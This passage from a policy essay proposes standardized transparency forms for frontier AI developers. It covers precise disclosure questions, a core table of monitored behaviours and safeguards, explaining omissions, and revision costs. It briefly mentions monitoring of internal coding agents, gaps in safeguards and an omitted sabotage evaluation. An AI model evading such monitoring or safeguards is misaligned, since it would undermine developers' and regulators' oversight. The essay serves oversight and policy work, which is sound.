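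Comparison also has drawbacks. At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, researchers presented a draft system for scoring the Hiroshima reports. Several participants objected strongly, fearing that simple rankings would discourage companies from taking part and reward those that presented themselves well. Bogen and colleagues add that some companies may resist comparison because it would expose their weaknesses. The participants' objections apply less to a compulsory, confidential report, since companies can't opt out and the public never sees a ranking.

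Firm questions also make a rule easier to enforce. Suppose a company writes that it "monitors important internal deployments", when its software covers 12 of its 15 services. An official could argue for a long time about whether the other three are important. If the form required the company to state how many services its software covers, the correct answer would be 12 of 15, and a false answer would be much easier to prove. The company might also spend less on legal review, because its lawyers could check a number rather than defend the wording.

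A precise question is useful only if its terms are precisely defined. One example is Charnock and colleagues' question about human review of training-pipeline changes. A company might make 1,000 changes in a quarter, with engineers reviewing the 200 largest, which contain 80% of the altered lines of code, and an AI system reviewing the rest. The company could truthfully report 20% or 80%, depending on whether it counts changes or lines. If a template didn't specify the unit, companies could report figures that looked comparable but weren't.

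### Testing a short core

A compromise would be to standardize a few questions and let developers explain the rest in their own words. Bogen and colleagues recommend something like this for the Hiroshima form, with a stable core, modules that the OECD can update, and examples of good answers. The four low-burden disclosures that Charnock and colleagues would put first are natural candidates for the core. The table shows a possible division between fixed answers and free text.

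| Priority disclosure | Fixed answer | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviours the developer monitors, and its planned responses | List of behaviours, with the date of each monitor's last test | What staff would do after an alert |
| How internal models' capabilities differ from public ones | Whether there is a material difference in each risk area | Evidence and remaining doubts |
| Safeguards in place | List for each service, with the date of the last check | Known gaps |
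| Share of training-pipeline changes that a human expert reviews | Percentage, in a unit that the form defines | How the experts review them |

Charnock and colleagues give reasons of varying strength to expect a low burden. For monitored behaviours, they point out that signatories of the EU Code must already report serious incidents throughout a model's life. But an incident report describes what went wrong, and a company could write one without having listed the behaviours it monitors. For capabilities, they rely on policies at Anthropic and OpenAI that already cover some internal models, but other developers may have no such policy.

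Their reasoning is more convincing for safeguards. OpenAI has described publicly how it monitors its internal coding agents, and Anthropic has committed to central logs that would reveal worrying behaviour and security threats, so both have something to report. Of the four, the share of changes that experts review is probably the most expensive to produce at first, for the reasons given earlier, and the cheapest to repeat once a company has a reliable count.

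The core's dated list of safeguards for each service would probably have exposed the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor conversations, described earlier. The core would be less useful for "code-helper", the service running a version that the safety team had never tested, because a company could accurately describe the tested version's capabilities without mentioning that staff were using another one. The form would need to identify both versions.

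The core also misses the model that moved from writing code to producing training data, because none of the four questions covers what a model does. A fifth question on uses would fix this at little extra cost to a company with an up-to-date inventory. Without that question, the company could not use the core for its European report.

Five questions will still leave out things that matter, so the form should end with an open question, such as what else has materially changed the risk. A reluctant company could still withhold bad news, but it would be harder for it to argue later that the form had no place to report it.

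The form would also need a rule for blank answers. It could require developers to explain omissions, as Delaney and colleagues recommend, so that a regulator can tell a deliberate choice from an oversight. They cite METR's assessment of GPT-5, which omitted some sabotage tests and stated that the model's limited ability to act on its own made them unnecessary. Anthropic's proposal would likewise require companies to identify and briefly justify redactions and omissions in their public documents. Explaining an omission in a sentence usually costs less than running an irrelevant test, and the developer can reuse the explanation in later reports for as long as the reason holds.

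Regulators would have to revise the form as models changed, and each revision would offset some of the savings developers had gained from it. The OECD launched the first Hiroshima form in February 2025 and, after a pilot, a second version about 15 months later. The OECD (2026) says it streamlined the new version partly to attract small and medium-sized companies. Streamlining may suit a broad voluntary scheme, but a regulator of frontier developers would probably want to add detail on internal use.

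Suppose a form saves a developer 5 hours on each quarterly report, but the developer needs 20 hours to adapt to each new version. If regulators revise the form every year, the developer saves no time overall, and if they revise it every 15 months, the developer saves 5 hours per version. Regulators could reduce the time spent adapting by keeping the core questions unchanged and revising only a separate list of recommended tests, which is the part most likely to go out of date. This would also let officials compare the core answers from year to year.
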